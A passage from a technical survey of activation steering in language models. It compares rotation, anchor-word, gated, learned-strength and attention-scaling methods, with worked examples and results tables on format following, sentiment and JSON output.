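Adding a vector changes an activation's length as well as its direction. The edit from (2, 1) to (3.8, 3.4) more than doubled the length, from about 2.24 to about 5.10. Later layers may rarely have received activations that long, so several methods rotate the activation toward the steering direction while keeping its length fixed.

To write this as a formula, let r be the length of h, and let w be the direction of whatever is left after removing the projection onto u, scaled to length 1. Then the rotated activation is

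h′ = r·(γ·u + √(1 − γ²)·w)

where γ is the target alignment, the cosine similarity between the new activation and u. The activation (3.8, 3.4) has an alignment of 0.98. Rotating (2, 1) to the same alignment gives about (1.67, 1.49), which is also the result of adding 3u and then shrinking the sum back to its original length.

This point projects to only 2.19, well below the reference mean of 5. It can't reach the mean, because an activation of length 2.24 can't project to more than 2.24 in any direction. "Moving toward the reference" therefore means matching an angle here rather than a position.

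Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, tested whether the angle or the length (the "norm") of an activation matters. They used seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets, one on truthfulness, one on toxicity and two on sentiment. They first trained linear classifiers to detect each property from the full activation, from the activation scaled to length 1, or from the length alone. For sentiment in short film reviews on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy was 92.5% with the full activation, 92.4% with the scaled activation and 53.4% with the length alone. Length alone was also close to chance for the other models and datasets, which gave the same pattern, so the information about these properties is in the angle.

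They then steered by rotating to a fixed alignment, and repeated this with the rotated activation stretched by up to 20%. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text as a multiple of its unsteered value, and the gain on the steered property in percentage points:

| Target alignment γ | Perplexity, same length | Perplexity, 20% longer | Gain, same length | Gain, 20% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
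| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.59 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.03 | 6.02 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.72 | 7.33 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.45 | 4.83 |

Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the angle controls the property and the length controls stability, since at γ = 0.7 the extra length nearly halves the perplexity and hardly changes the gain. Their conclusion is correct but of limited use, because a model with 83 times its normal perplexity is still broken. The more useful lesson is to stop at a moderate angle, since at γ = 0.3 the model still works reasonably well, the gain is already close to its maximum, and the length makes no difference.

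They attribute the effect at high strengths to the fixed length, which leaves less room for everything else the activation has to represent. This is consistent with the geometry. If an activation starts at right angles to u and rotates to γ = 0.7 at the same length, everything in it other than the steered property shrinks to √(1 − 0.49), or 71% of its former size. Plain addition doesn't shrink it. When Aparin and Gaintseva chose the strength of addition separately for each token to reach the same angle as rotation, addition did far less damage than rotation at high strengths.

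They also added the same vector at the same strength to every token's activation, then shrank each activation back to its original length. This too leaves less room for everything else in the activation, but the outputs were about as good as without the shrinking, so lack of room is at best an incomplete explanation. Variation in the angles between tokens also seems to matter, because at equal average alignment, turning every activation by the same number of degrees did much more damage than adding the same vector to each one.

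### Anchor Words Tuning: editing the last activation

All the edits so far need example texts to find the direction. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Your Model's Value Distinction*, use lists of words instead. Their method, Anchor Words Tuning, edits only the final activation, just before the model uses it to score every possible next token. For film reviews, they chose nine positive anchor words, such as "good", "awesome" and "enjoy", and nine negative ones, such as "bad", "awful" and "hate".

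The idea came from comparing models before and after training on human preferences. After a GPT-2 model was trained to write positive film reviews, it scored positive words above negative ones by a much wider margin at every step, even when the next word was something like "the". In Llama-2's chat model, however, the margin was barely wider than in the base model until a system prompt for positive reviews was added.

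Anchor Words Tuning widens this gap directly. Each word in the vocabulary has its own list of numbers e in the model's output matrix, and the word's score is the product h·e. The gap is the average score of the positive words minus the average score of the negative ones:

φ(h) = average of h·e over positive words − average of h·e over negative words

At each token, the method adjusts the activation h by gradient ascent to increase φ, with a penalty λ·‖h′ − h‖² for moving the adjusted activation h′ too far from h. Yang and colleagues note that taking a limited number of small steps can replace the penalty.

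The gap is equal to h·d, where d is the average e of the positive words minus the average e of the negative words, so its gradient is d, whatever h is. Without the penalty, n steps of size α add nα·d. The penalty doesn't depend on where h started either, so the total change is still the same at every token when it is included. The formulas therefore describe constant steering with a difference in means, taken over words instead of texts. Because only the output matrix comes after the edit, the edit raises or lowers each vocabulary word's score by the same amount in every context.

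The right words for general helpfulness and harmlessness are hard to list by hand, so Yang and colleagues picked ten for each side automatically, by comparing the probabilities from a chat model and its base model. They then steered the base models with 60 steps of size 0.5. On Llama-2-7B, the average score from a separate reward model, which rates answers, rose from 2.48 to 2.84 with steering. A safety prompt raised it only to 2.58, but this is a rather weak baseline because base models are not good at following prompts. The fully trained chat model scored 4.19. On the 13-billion-parameter version, steering raised the score from 2.52 to 3.07, against 4.43 for the chat model. Steering with a few words therefore achieved between a fifth and a third of the gain from full training.

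They also trained a matrix to turn the activations of negative reviews into those of positive ones, but it performed poorly, which they attributed to the difficulty of mapping one space onto the other. The training data may also have contributed. The fifth token of a negative review doesn't correspond to any particular token in a positive one, and a matrix trained on arbitrary pairs tends to predict something close to the average positive activation, whatever the context. Activation Transport avoids this problem by matching values by rank.

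A fixed bonus for certain words suits sentiment, which depends a lot on vocabulary. It suits JSON much less, because a closing brace is wrong in nearly every position.

### Why pushing away is harder

Moving activations toward a JSON reference gives them a definite end point. Moving them away doesn't, because nearly every other point in the space is "not JSON", and many of those points don't correspond to sensible text. Similarly, the prompt "don't answer in JSON" doesn't specify whether the answer should be prose, a table, Python code or even gibberish. Subtracting the steering vector moves the activations to a point in the opposite direction, which isn't guaranteed to correspond to anything meaningful.

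*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model trained so that each of thousands of named concepts has its own direction. Subtracting the direction for "academic and commercial publishing" from the output lowered the scores of words about publishing, as intended, but also raised the scores of words that happened to point the other way, including "problem" and "breakpoints".

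If a word's alignment with the concept is a, subtracting the concept at strength s changes the word's score by −s·a. With s = 10, a word with an alignment of 0.5 loses 5 points, but an unrelated word with an alignment of −0.3 gains 3. The paper's method instead subtracts s·max(0, a), so the first word still loses 5 points and the second word's score stays the same. This only works on the final scores, where each number belongs to a known word. The method also pushes activations away from the concept in the model's earlier layers, where this filter doesn't apply.

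Removing something from a model's output is often easier than adding something. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tried to replace one answer with another by suppressing the internal features behind the first and amplifying those behind the second. In the most common result, the old answer disappeared but the intended one did not appear. According to the paper, suppression only has to disrupt enough of the features that produce the old answer, while amplification needs features that identify the new one specifically.

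Suppression can also remove useful behavior. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) subtracted an SAE feature for checking an answer from several perspectives while a reasoning model solved competition math problems from AIME 2024. The model checked its answers this way 9 times per response instead of 13, and its accuracy fell from 46.67% to 43.33%. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the drop is one problem and could easily be chance.

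Pushing away is much less of a problem when the property has a real opposite. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) compared vectors for positive and negative sentiment. The positive-minus-negative vector had a win ratio of 0.64 on positive prompts and 0.16 on negative ones, while the reversed vector had 0.21 and 0.72. Each vector did well only on prompts that matched its own sentiment, which is a defect given the paper's goal of strengthening sentiment of either kind. But for someone who wants fewer negative reviews, it means that pushing away from "negative" moves the output toward positive sentiment. Removing hedges such as "perhaps" is similar, since the alternative is direct assertion.

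When a concept has no natural opposite, an experimenter can still choose a reference to move activations toward. Rodríguez and colleagues did this for image generators, which often draw a pink elephant when the prompt says there isn't one. They fitted the transport maps from prompts that include a pink elephant to the same prompts without one, so moving away from pink elephants meant moving toward ordinary pictures. As they raised the strength from 0 to 1, the elephant gradually faded from a picture of a plate of food. The classifier-weight method removed the unwanted object only at strengths that also destroyed the rest of the picture.

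### Keeping a word out

The difficulty is clearest when the task is to avoid a single word. In their vocabulary check on "fish", Stolfo and colleagues found that a vector built from instructions to avoid a word often makes that word more likely, so they subtracted the vector for including it instead.

To set the strength, the researchers started from the reference-mean formula and tried nearby values on held-out examples. On Phi-3 and Gemma-2-2B, the banned words became significantly less frequent, whether or not the prompt also contained the ban. One prompt asked for the steps to document something in SAP, a business software package, without using the word "step". Phi-3 wrote "By following these steps" when given only the instruction, and "By following this comprehensive guide" when the vector was also subtracted.

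Telling a model not to use a word can make the word more likely, but it usually makes it less likely. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 prompts with an obvious one-word answer, such as the capital of France, and banned that answer. The model still used the banned word in 5% of samples when the word had been unlikely before the ban (a probability below 0.2), and in 44% when it had been very likely (0.8 or more). The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of the prompts where the model used the word, and in 13% of those where it did not. Most failures were cases where the ban lowered the probability too little. Among the very likely words, the ban cut the probability by 0.90 when it worked and by only 0.19 when it failed.

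Rana also looked for where in the model the ban takes effect. Replacing the activations with those from a run without the ban made no difference in the early layers. In layers 20 to 27 (the last is 27), it raised the banned word's probability by up to 0.38 in cases where the ban had worked. This may explain Stolfo and colleagues' result, since a vector taken from an earlier layer might contain the mention of the word but little of the later computation that suppresses it. That is a guess, because the two studies used different models.

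### When the sign is wrong

Adding a vector that detects a property well can steer the model away from that property. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, studied steering inside attention heads, the parallel units in each layer's attention part. They computed a difference-in-means vector for each head's output. For some heads, texts with the property reliably projected further along the vector than texts without it, yet adding the vector made the property weaker in the model's answers and subtracting it made the property stronger. They found such vectors in all three models they tested, across five properties.

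The reversal is consistent across prompts, so these vectors are not just noisy. Torop and colleagues found that adding a normal vector raises the projections in later heads that also detect the property, as if the property were present, while adding an inverted one lowers them. They don't claim that this explains the reversal, but they can use it to identify, without generating any text, which vectors need their sign flipped. They tested this on Inference-Time Intervention, an established method that steers the heads that best detect a property. Flipping the signs where needed improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%.

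The study covers single heads, and the residual stream, which sums the output of many heads, may behave better. Still, testing a vector with both signs on a few prompts takes little compute. The best strength may also differ between the two directions. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, which trains vectors together with their strengths, notes that extending its method to suppression would require a separate set of strengths.

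## Which layers and tokens to change, and how strongly

A steering vector that works well at one layer can do nothing at another, and researchers mostly find the right layer by trial and error. Stolfo and colleagues tested a range of layers on 96 requests kept separate from the test set, eight for each format instruction. At each layer they applied the edit, generated answers and used IFEval's checking program to count how many followed the instruction.

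They also had to detect layers where the edit damaged the text. Having GPT-4o grade every answer would have cost too much, so they measured perplexity with GPT-2 instead. They threw out any layer that gave even one answer with a perplexity below 2.5, because text that repeats itself is very easy to predict. From the remaining layers they chose the one with the highest compliance, or the earliest in a tie. If no layer beat the unsteered model, they did not steer at all.

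With eight requests per instruction, measured compliance changes in steps of 12.5 percentage points, so the chosen layer is a rough estimate. The procedure also depends on the checking program. IFEval's test for sections checks that they are present but not that they contain text, so an edit that produces empty sections passes. One steered answer listed Kentucky, Missouri and Mississippi among the thirteen original colonies, an error that neither IFEval nor a perplexity check would detect.

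### The layers used for format instructions

Heyman and Vandeputte steered the same four models at the layers they say worked best for Stolfo and colleagues' method. The table gives the layer they used for each format instruction. The number in brackets is the layer Stolfo and colleagues report for prompts without a written instruction, or "none" where no layer helped.

| Instruction | Phi-3-mini | Gemma-2-2B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
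|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some words in capitals | 7 (18) | 10 (21) | 16 (12) | 15 (16) |
| All capitals | 27 (28) | 12 (11) | 29 (28) | 27 (28) |
| All lowercase | 19 (18) | 18 (17) | 19 (18) | 24 (22) |
| Choice of set answers | 16 (none) | 13 (none) | 16 (none) | 21 (none) |
| JSON | 16 (none) | 13 (none) | 16 (16) | 21 (none) |
| Multiple sections | 16 (none) | 13 (none) | 16 (none) | 21 (none) |
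| Bullet points | 16 (20) | 16 (5) | 16 (24) | 9 (16) |
| Highlighted passages | 21 (26) | 13 (5) | 25 (24) | 39 (12) |
| Title | 16 (none) | 13 (none) | 16 (none) | 21 (34) |
| No commas | 21 (10) | 12 (11) | 15 (14) | 24 (22) |
| Closing phrase | 16 (none) | 13 (none) | 16 (none) | 21 (none) |
| Quotation marks | 21 (26) | 14 (11) | 16 (none) | 21 (34) |

The recurring values 16, 13, 16 and 21 are exactly half of the models' 32, 26, 32 and 42 layers. They fill all 19 cells where the earlier search found nothing, so they are almost certainly a default for cases without a measured optimum, though neither paper states this. Seven more cells also have the halfway layer, which may be a real result in those cases. Of the other 22 cells, eight are exactly one higher than Stolfo and colleagues' layer, presumably because one team counts layers from 1 and the other from 0.

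For JSON on three of the four models, these numbers are no evidence that the middle layers are the right place to steer, or that steering fails. Xie got a near-perfect JSON result on one of those three, Gemma-2-9B-it, also using a difference in means. Xie fixed the layer in advance at 31, about three-quarters of the way up, and added twice the average difference. Stolfo and colleagues tried only one strength at each layer, the one that reaches the reference mean, so their search could have missed a layer that works at a higher strength.

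Some methods pick layers without generating any text. *In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) uses each layer's steering vector as a classifier and steers at every layer where it separates examples with the property from examples without it with an F1 score above 0.7 (on a scale from 0 to 1). This takes little compute, but a direction can detect a property well and still steer the wrong way, as Torop and colleagues' inverted vectors show.

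The effect of a written instruction can also help identify which layer to steer. Heyman and Vandeputte measured how much each layer itself adds to an instruction's effect on the activations. For eight of nine combinations of model and persona, the layer already used for single-layer steering was either the last layer that added a lot or the one right after it. By that point most of the instruction's effect is in the residual stream, so one edit there can substitute for the instruction. They did not check whether this also holds for formats.

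### One layer or all of them

An instruction in the prompt can act at every layer, because attention in each layer can read it again, whereas a single edit has to do everything at once. Heyman and Vandeputte trained constant steering vectors for one layer or for all layers together, then measured accuracy on IFEval's format requests with the instruction left out of the prompt:

| Model | No steering | One layer | All layers |
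|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 11.9% | 11.6% | 61.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.6% | 10.7% | 36.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.8% | 19.0% | 69.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11.4% | 13.4% | 50.4% |

Steering all layers instead of one lowered the coherence score that a judge model gave by 8 points out of 100 on Mistral and by 2 to 4 points on the other models.

The table probably exaggerates the difference, because the strength was fixed at 1 and many of the single layers were just the default layer halfway through the model. For personas, the researchers tuned the strength so that steered answers were as coherent as prompted ones, and the gap was still large. The average trait score rose from 57 to 96 on Llama-3.2-3B, from 50 to 91 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 49 to 84 on Qwen2.5-7B.

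Training the vectors together matters because the residual stream is a running sum, so a difference in means at layer 16 already contains most of the difference at layer 15. Adding both would count the same shift twice, and adding one at all 32 layers would count it many times. Joint training can instead divide the shift between layers. In Heyman and Vandeputte's comparison for sycophancy, the vectors trained for all layers were nearly orthogonal to those trained for one layer alone.

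### Prompt tokens or response tokens

An edit to the prompt's tokens still affects later tokens after the edit stops, because attention carries the change forward. Activation Addition relies on this, while Contrastive Activation Addition edits only the tokens after the prompt. Stolfo and colleagues edited every token, because models tend to follow an instruction less closely as they write more.

Steering the question as well as the response seems to make little difference, at least for personas. Heyman and Vandeputte trained constant single-layer vectors in two ways on three models and applied each either to the response alone or to both the question and the response. At equal coherence, including the question changed the trait score by less than 2 points out of 100 in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, on Llama-3.2-3B, it raised the score from 64.8 to 72.5. They didn't test this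 for formats, where they steered only the response.

### Oversteering

Xie steered Gemma-2-2B with an SAE feature that makes it open its answers to maths problems with "Since", which often leads into a worked solution. Adding the feature to every token at strength 600 was too strong; the model wrote "Since Since Since" and never attempted the problem. At 200 it still solved some problems, but fewer than with the decaying strength described below.

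This is likely because the feature raises the score of "Since" at every position, including the one right after "Since". A strength high enough to make "Since" the first word is then also high enough to make it the second, where another word belongs.

This kind of collapse lowers perplexity, which is why Stolfo and colleagues looked for low values. Other kinds of collapse raise it. Vogels and colleagues give an example in which Gemma-2-2B, steered with a rival method called MERA, produces an answer that breaks down into fragments such as "here" and "for the" between asterisks. On the same dataset, average perplexity was 18.1 with MERA and 7.9 with the method Vogels and colleagues propose. A quality check on steered text should therefore reject both very low and very high perplexity.

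Collapse is also easier to spot than milder damage. When Stolfo and colleagues steered a model to write in capital letters, one answer became repetitive but stayed in capitals, so it still passed the format test. GPT-4o's quality score for it fell from 1 to 0.4.

### A strength that decays

If only the first few words need a push, the push can fade. Xie replaces the fixed strength α with

α_t = α × (1 / (1 + ω·t))^k

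where t counts the generated tokens from 0, and ω and k control how quickly the strength falls. With α = 400, ω = 0.5 and k = 3, the first token gets the full 400, the third gets 50 and the tenth about 2.4. The method also typically scales each edited activation back to its original length.

The push has to decay quickly. With k = 1, the tenth token would still get a push of 73, and accuracy on maths problems was lower with k = 1 or 2 than with 3 or 4. Fast decay works here because the opening words largely determine whether the model will reason step by step, and after that it can continue from its own text.

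Xie switched the decay off (k = 0) for format instructions. That makes sense for lowercase, where a single capital anywhere in the answer breaks the rule. It is less clearly needed for JSON, because an opening brace already constrains much of what follows, but Xie does not report testing decay on JSON.

### In-Distribution Steering

A schedule based on token position t applies the same strength to the fifth token of every answer. Vogels and colleagues instead compute the strength from each activation, using the greatest strength at which the changed activation still resembles those from the target group.

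The method first sorts prompts by whether the model shows the target behaviour by itself, and records the activation at the last token of each. The difference between the two groups' average activations is the steering vector v. The target group is described using only its main directions of variation, enough to cover 40% of the variance, because distances are not very informative in thousands of dimensions with few samples. The method then measures an activation's distance from the group's centre with the Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to differences in directions where the group varies less. The limit ε is the distance within which 95% of the target group lies.

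For each token, the strength is

α = the largest value for which d(h + α·v) ≤ ε

where d is that distance. Squaring both sides gives a quadratic condition on α, aα² + bα + c ≤ 0, so the answer is the larger root, (−b + √(b² − 4ac)) / 2a. If moving along v never brings the activation inside the limit, there is no root, and the method uses −b/2a, which takes it as close as possible.

Suppose JSON activations have an average projection of 5, as in the earlier example, and 95% of them lie between 3 and 7. In-Distribution Steering moves an activation at 2 to 7, the far edge of the group, whereas Stolfo and colleagues' rule would move it to 5. In-Distribution Steering also moves an activation at 8 back to 7. It therefore steers most tokens more strongly than Stolfo and colleagues' rule does.

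Vogels and colleagues tested it on six models with three open-ended tasks: refusing harmful requests, hallucinating and preferring short-term rewards. They scored each method from −1 to 1, where 1 means that steering fixed every answer that lacked the behaviour and −1 that it broke every answer that had it. Averaging their results over all models and tasks gives:

| Method | Score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
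| In-Distribution Steering | 0.55 | 4.7 |
| Fixed strength 1 | 0.32 | 4.3 |
| Fixed strength 1.5 | 0.27 | 4.6 |
| MERA | 0.18 | 7.7 |

The comparison somewhat favors In-Distribution Steering. MERA pushes each activation up to a fixed threshold, which the researchers calibrated on a dataset of spam text messages, and this may be why MERA collapsed on refusals. They also tried only two fixed strengths and did not tune them for each task. On refusals, a fixed strength of 1 did about as well as In-Distribution Steering and had lower perplexity on all six models.

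The usable range of fixed strengths can be narrow. On Llama-3.2-1B, raising the strength from 1 to 1.5 cut the refusal score from 0.73 to 0.05. A rule that finds a reasonable strength without tuning is therefore useful, even if a well-tuned fixed strength can sometimes match it.

None of these tasks involves formats. The method also has a weakness in common with Stolfo and colleagues' reference mean, because both estimate normal activations from only the last token of a prompt.

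### Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering

Sometimes the right strength is zero. A vector that removes toxic language does nothing useful for a question about geography, but it still disturbs the activations. Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering*, add a gate to each layer, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the edit to apply:

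h′ = (1 − g(h))·h + g(h)·T(h)

Here T is any edit from the previous section, and g(h) is the gate, which scales the edit from none at 0 to full at 1. If T adds 3u, a gate of 0.1 reduces the addition to 0.3u.

The gate is a linear classifier, σ(θ·h + b), trained on text with the unwanted property and a control set of text that steering should leave alone. The researchers average the activations over each text before training because the toxic tokens in a sentence aren't labelled. At run time, the gate scores each token separately. If a layer's classifier is poor, its output stays near 0.5 and the layer steers every token moderately. The user can skip such a layer instead.

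The gate also limits overshooting across layers. Once an edit at layer 10 has moved an activation away from the unwanted group, the gate at layer 11 gives a lower value, so the edit there is weaker. The gate adds only about two operations for each number in the activation.

Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues mainly worked on toxicity, where adding the gate to the edits improved the trade-off between removing toxic text and keeping the model's general abilities. Negative anchoring of hedges is a similar problem, since most sentences contain no "perhaps" to remove. The gate is much less useful for "always answer in JSON", because nearly every request needs the edit. It would be more useful if only some requests, such as those for data, needed JSON answers. The paper also trains gates jointly with the edits, which matters when several edits run at once.

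### What a prompt does to each token

A written instruction changes activations too, so Heyman and Vandeputte measured what it does at each token and tried to copy it. They first had the model write an answer with the instruction in the prompt. Then they ran the same answer through the model again, this time after a prompt without the instruction, and subtracted:

Δᵢ = a(prompt with instruction, answer up to token i) − a(prompt without it, answer up to token i)

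The answer is identical in both runs, so the difference Δᵢ comes entirely from the instruction.

The length of Δᵢ varies a great deal from token to token, so constant steering is not a good imitation of a prompt. The instruction has barely any effect at some tokens and its strongest effects at sentence boundaries and at branching points, where the answer could still go more than one way. In one example, the user complains that traditional holidays have become too commercial and asks whether the model agrees. An instruction to be sycophantic can affect the answer much more just before the model writes that it "wholeheartedly" shares the user's feelings than halfway through that word, which the model writes as three tokens.

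Stolfo and colleagues vary the steering strength by token so that every token ends up with the same projection. A prompt's effect isn't uniform across tokens, which counts against this approach.

Heyman and Vandeputte's own rule, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), learns the strength from the activation:

h′ = h + α·λ(h)·z, where λ(h) = ReLU(w·h + b)

The steering vector z is the same for every token, but the weights w and the number b determine how strongly to apply it at each one. If w·h + b is −0.5 at some token, ReLU turns it into 0 and the activation does not change. If it is 2, the activation moves by 2α·z, where α is the overall strength, which the user can set.

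To train z, w and b, they collect answers the model wrote with the instruction in the prompt, and keep those that a judge finds coherent and that show the property. They either minimise the squared difference between the steered and prompted activations, or maximise the probability of the prompted answer. An extra loss term keeps λ from becoming zero for every token.

This gate has the same form as a layer of a small neural network and looks similar to the one in Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering. However, it learns to make λ large where an instruction would have had a large effect, whereas the other gate learns to open where a token resembles unwanted text.

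The learned strengths make a big difference when steering a single layer. PSR reached 55% to 66% on the IFEval requests, where constant steering barely beat no steering on most models. When steering all layers, constant steering was good at personas, and PSR was only slightly better on two of the three models.

Comparing the steered activations with prompted ones helps to explain this. A constant edit at a single layer left that layer's activations further from the prompted ones than no steering did. In later layers, the activations were closer than without steering, and the edit's effect had started to concentrate on the same tokens as a prompt's. The model can evidently correct some of the mismatch if enough layers remain after the edit.

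PSR assumes that an instruction moves activations along one direction, with only the distance varying. For several IFEval instructions, training hardly reduced the difference between the steered and prompted activations, so one direction was not enough. Maximising the probability of the answer worked better for these instructions, since the model can then produce the same text without matching the prompted activations.

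### DIRECTER: checking each token against the plain model

*Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (Kang and Kim, 2026) introduces DIRECTER, which judges an edit by the next token, whereas all the remedies so far use the activations. DIRECTER also needs no steering vector. It works by making the model attend more to the instruction, so the instruction must be in the prompt.

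In attention, the model computes a query for the current token and a key and a value for each earlier token, each of which is a list of numbers. The product of the query and a token's key determines how much of that token's value is added to the current activation. Software caches the keys and values to avoid recomputing them. DIRECTER multiplies the cached keys of the instruction's tokens by 100 in the layers it steers.

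For each new token, it then proceeds as follows:

1. Run the plain model and note its favourite next token.
2. If the runner-up is less than half as probable as the favourite, use the plain prediction.
3. Otherwise, run the model again with the instruction's keys scaled up in all layers.
4. Accept the result if the steered favourite had at least half the probability of the plain favourite in the plain run.
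5. If it did not, steer only half as many layers and try again, until a result passes or no layers remain.

Suppose the plain model gives "Here" a probability of 0.5 and an opening brace 0.3. If steering makes the brace the most likely token, DIRECTER accepts it, because 0.3 is more than half of 0.5. A token with a plain probability of 0.05 would fail. Step 2 saves time because no other token could pass if the runner-up is too improbable.

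When DIRECTER reduces the number of layers it steers, it keeps the most influential ones. It ranks the layers once, before generating the answer, by scaling the keys in one layer at a time and measuring how much the inputs and outputs of attention change across the whole model.

Any factor from 10 to 100,000 worked about as well as 100, probably because attention weights have to add up to 1. Once a few instruction tokens have nearly all the weight in a layer, scaling their keys further changes nothing. This also explains why Kang and Kim adjust the number of layers rather than the factor.

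They compared DIRECTER on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with prompting and with two earlier methods that also change attention. PASTA reduces attention to everything except the instruction in selected attention heads, and SpotLight raises the instruction's share of attention to a target. The tests were IFEval, LIFBench (instructions about long lists and documents) and a set of school maths problems that the model had to answer in a given JSON structure. All figures are percentages:

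| Method | Maths: format | Maths: answer | LIFBench: list / one document / several | IFEval: whole prompts | IFEval: single instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 79.2 | 82.7 | 63.4 / 68.6 / 40.9 | 73.5 | 81.5 | 70.0 |
| Instruction in asterisks | 83.1 | 82.9 | 64.3 / 66.9 / 44.9 | 75.3 | 82.1 | 71.4 |
| Instruction in quotation marks | 77.5 | 84.0 | 63.4 / 69.9 / 41.0 | 72.7 | 80.8 | 69.9 |
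| Examples in the prompt | 98.9 | 87.1 | 55.5 / 57.7 / 42.2 | 74.8 | 82.2 | 71.2 |
| PASTA, default | 99.2 | 48.1 | 61.1 / 62.8 / 22.5 | 66.7 | 75.5 | 62.3 |
| PASTA, tuned | 98.9 | 62.7 | 61.8 / 66.0 / 47.8 | 76.5 | 83.4 | 71.0 |
| SpotLight, default | 98.8 | 38.0 | 55.2 / 56.3 / 36.8 | 59.7 | 71.3 | 59.4 |
| SpotLight, tuned | 95.4 | 78.7 | 61.4 / 70.8 / 38.8 | 76.3 | 83.6 | 72.1 |
| DIRECTER | 99.1 | 86.9 | 64.4 / 70.0 / 51.7 | 78.8 | 84.8 | 76.5 |

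The maths columns show that oversteering can lower accuracy without visibly breaking the output, so measuring format alone would miss it. At their default settings, PASTA and SpotLight got the JSON structure right about 99% of the time, but correct answers fell from 82.7% to 48.1% with PASTA and 38.0% with SpotLight. This is plausibly because attention is limited, and more attention to the JSON instruction leaves less for the maths problem.

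DIRECTER avoided this, but so did putting examples in the prompt, which scored 98.9% and 87.1% on the same problems. DIRECTER did better than examples on IFEval and especially on long documents, where examples hurt performance.

The rival methods were also at a disadvantage. Kang and Kim selected PASTA's attention heads with 10 or 11 examples per benchmark, compared with up to 1,000 in the original work, and had to reimplement SpotLight from its description because its code was not public. The gain over no steering was 4.3 points on Llama-3.1-8B (the average of the two IFEval columns), but it was smaller on other models, ranging from 0.3 points on Llama-3.2-1B to 3.2 on Qwen2.5-3B.

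Some of DIRECTER's gain may not come from targeting the instruction. Average accuracy on IFEval was 77.5% without steering and 81.8% with DIRECTER. Scaling the keys of random prompt tokens instead gave 79.2% (± 1.1 points). Choosing layers at random gave 80.2%, and keeping the least influential layers instead of the most influential gave 79.0%. The plausibility test makes even a poorly targeted edit fairly harmless, because at each step the edit can at worst replace the most likely token with one at least half as likely.

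Without the test, steering a fixed number of layers throughout the answer helped slightly with one or two layers, but did increasing damage with more. Adding the test to PASTA and SpotLight at their default settings recovered much of the performance they had lost on IFEval. The slowdown is modest, at about 16% fewer tokens per second than the plain model.

The same test would work poorly for steering vectors that replace a written instruction. Without "answer in JSON" in the prompt, the plain model usually gives an opening brace a very low probability, so the test would reject the token a JSON answer has to start with.

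## Valid JSON and other output formats

Two experiments on steering for JSON had opposite results. Xie steered a model with no format instructions, and nearly every answer came out as JSON. *From Golden Gate Bridge to Broken JSON* (Panahi, 2026) steered a model that already produced valid JSON 86.8% of the time, and the rate fell to 24.4%. Both added a difference-in-means vector at a constant strength, so the general method can't explain why the results differed.

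### Two opposite results for JSON

Xie tested Gemma-2-9B-it on about a fifth of 409 JSON requests derived from IFEval. With the steering vector added, 97.56% of the answers passed (80 of 82). Adding "JSON" to the end of the request got 67.07%, and the best SAE feature got 43.9%. Adding "fastjson", the string that opened every steered answer, to the request also did worse than steering, so the vector affects more than the first word.

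An answer that starts with "fastjson" is not valid JSON, so a program would have to strip the word before parsing it. Xie does not explain how the scoring dealt with this. IFEval's "loose" scoring, which Stolfo and colleagues used, also accepts an answer that passes once its first line is removed, so these answers could have passed if "fastjson" was on its own line.

The SAE feature may have done worse because it captures only part of the difference-in-means vector. The two have a cosine similarity of 0.446, so the feature accounts for about a fifth (0.446²) of that vector's squared length. Some of the rest could be other JSON features. Xie tested these only one at a time and suggests that combining them would work better.

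Panahi used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a base model (one without training to follow instructions) with half a billion parameters. The task was to find personal data in a text and list it in this form:

`[{"text": "John Doe", "label": "name"}]`

The steering vector came from 100 pairs. One side of each pair was well-formed JSON with the right items, and the other was malformed JSON or a list with the wrong items. Panahi added the vector at layers 12 to 15 of 24 and tried strengths of 0.5, 1, 2 and 5. The results on 500 texts were as follows, where F1 combines the share of listed items that are right with the share of right items that the model found:

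| Model | Valid JSON | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 86.8% | 7.7% |
| Base model, steered | 24.4% | 1.5% |
| Fine-tuned on 1,000 examples | 96.6% | 91.2% |

The first row shows that valid output can still have the wrong content, as the base model mostly wrote well-formed lists of the wrong things. Fine-tuning fixed this in about half an hour on one GPU.

Steering also reduced the fully fine-tuned model's rate of valid JSON from 96.6% to 36.8%, a loss of 59.8 points. Panahi gives the loss as 30.6 points, but that figure compares the steered model with a weaker one that had only four layers fine-tuned and scored 67.4%. Keeping the vector on during fine-tuning, so that the weights could adapt to it, lowered the rate further, to 31.6%.

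### What could explain the difference

The experiments differ in almost every respect:

| | Xie | Panahi |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemma-2-9B-it, trained to follow instructions | Qwen2.5-0.5B, base model |
| Pairs | Request with and without "answer in JSON" | Good and bad JSON lists |
| Layers | 31 of 42 | 12, 13, 14 and 15 of 24 |
| Strength | 2 | 0.5 to 5 at each layer |
| What the vector had to do | Switch from prose to JSON | Repair JSON that was already 86.8% valid |

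The choice of pairs is probably the most important difference. Xie subtracts the bare request from the request for JSON, which leaves largely the shift from prose to JSON. Panahi's pairs have JSON or something close to it on both sides, so this shift mostly cancels, leaving the average difference between good lists and bad ones. But lists can be bad in many unrelated ways. One lacks a quotation mark, another has an extra comma, and a third is valid but labels a name as an email address. These differences may have no common direction.

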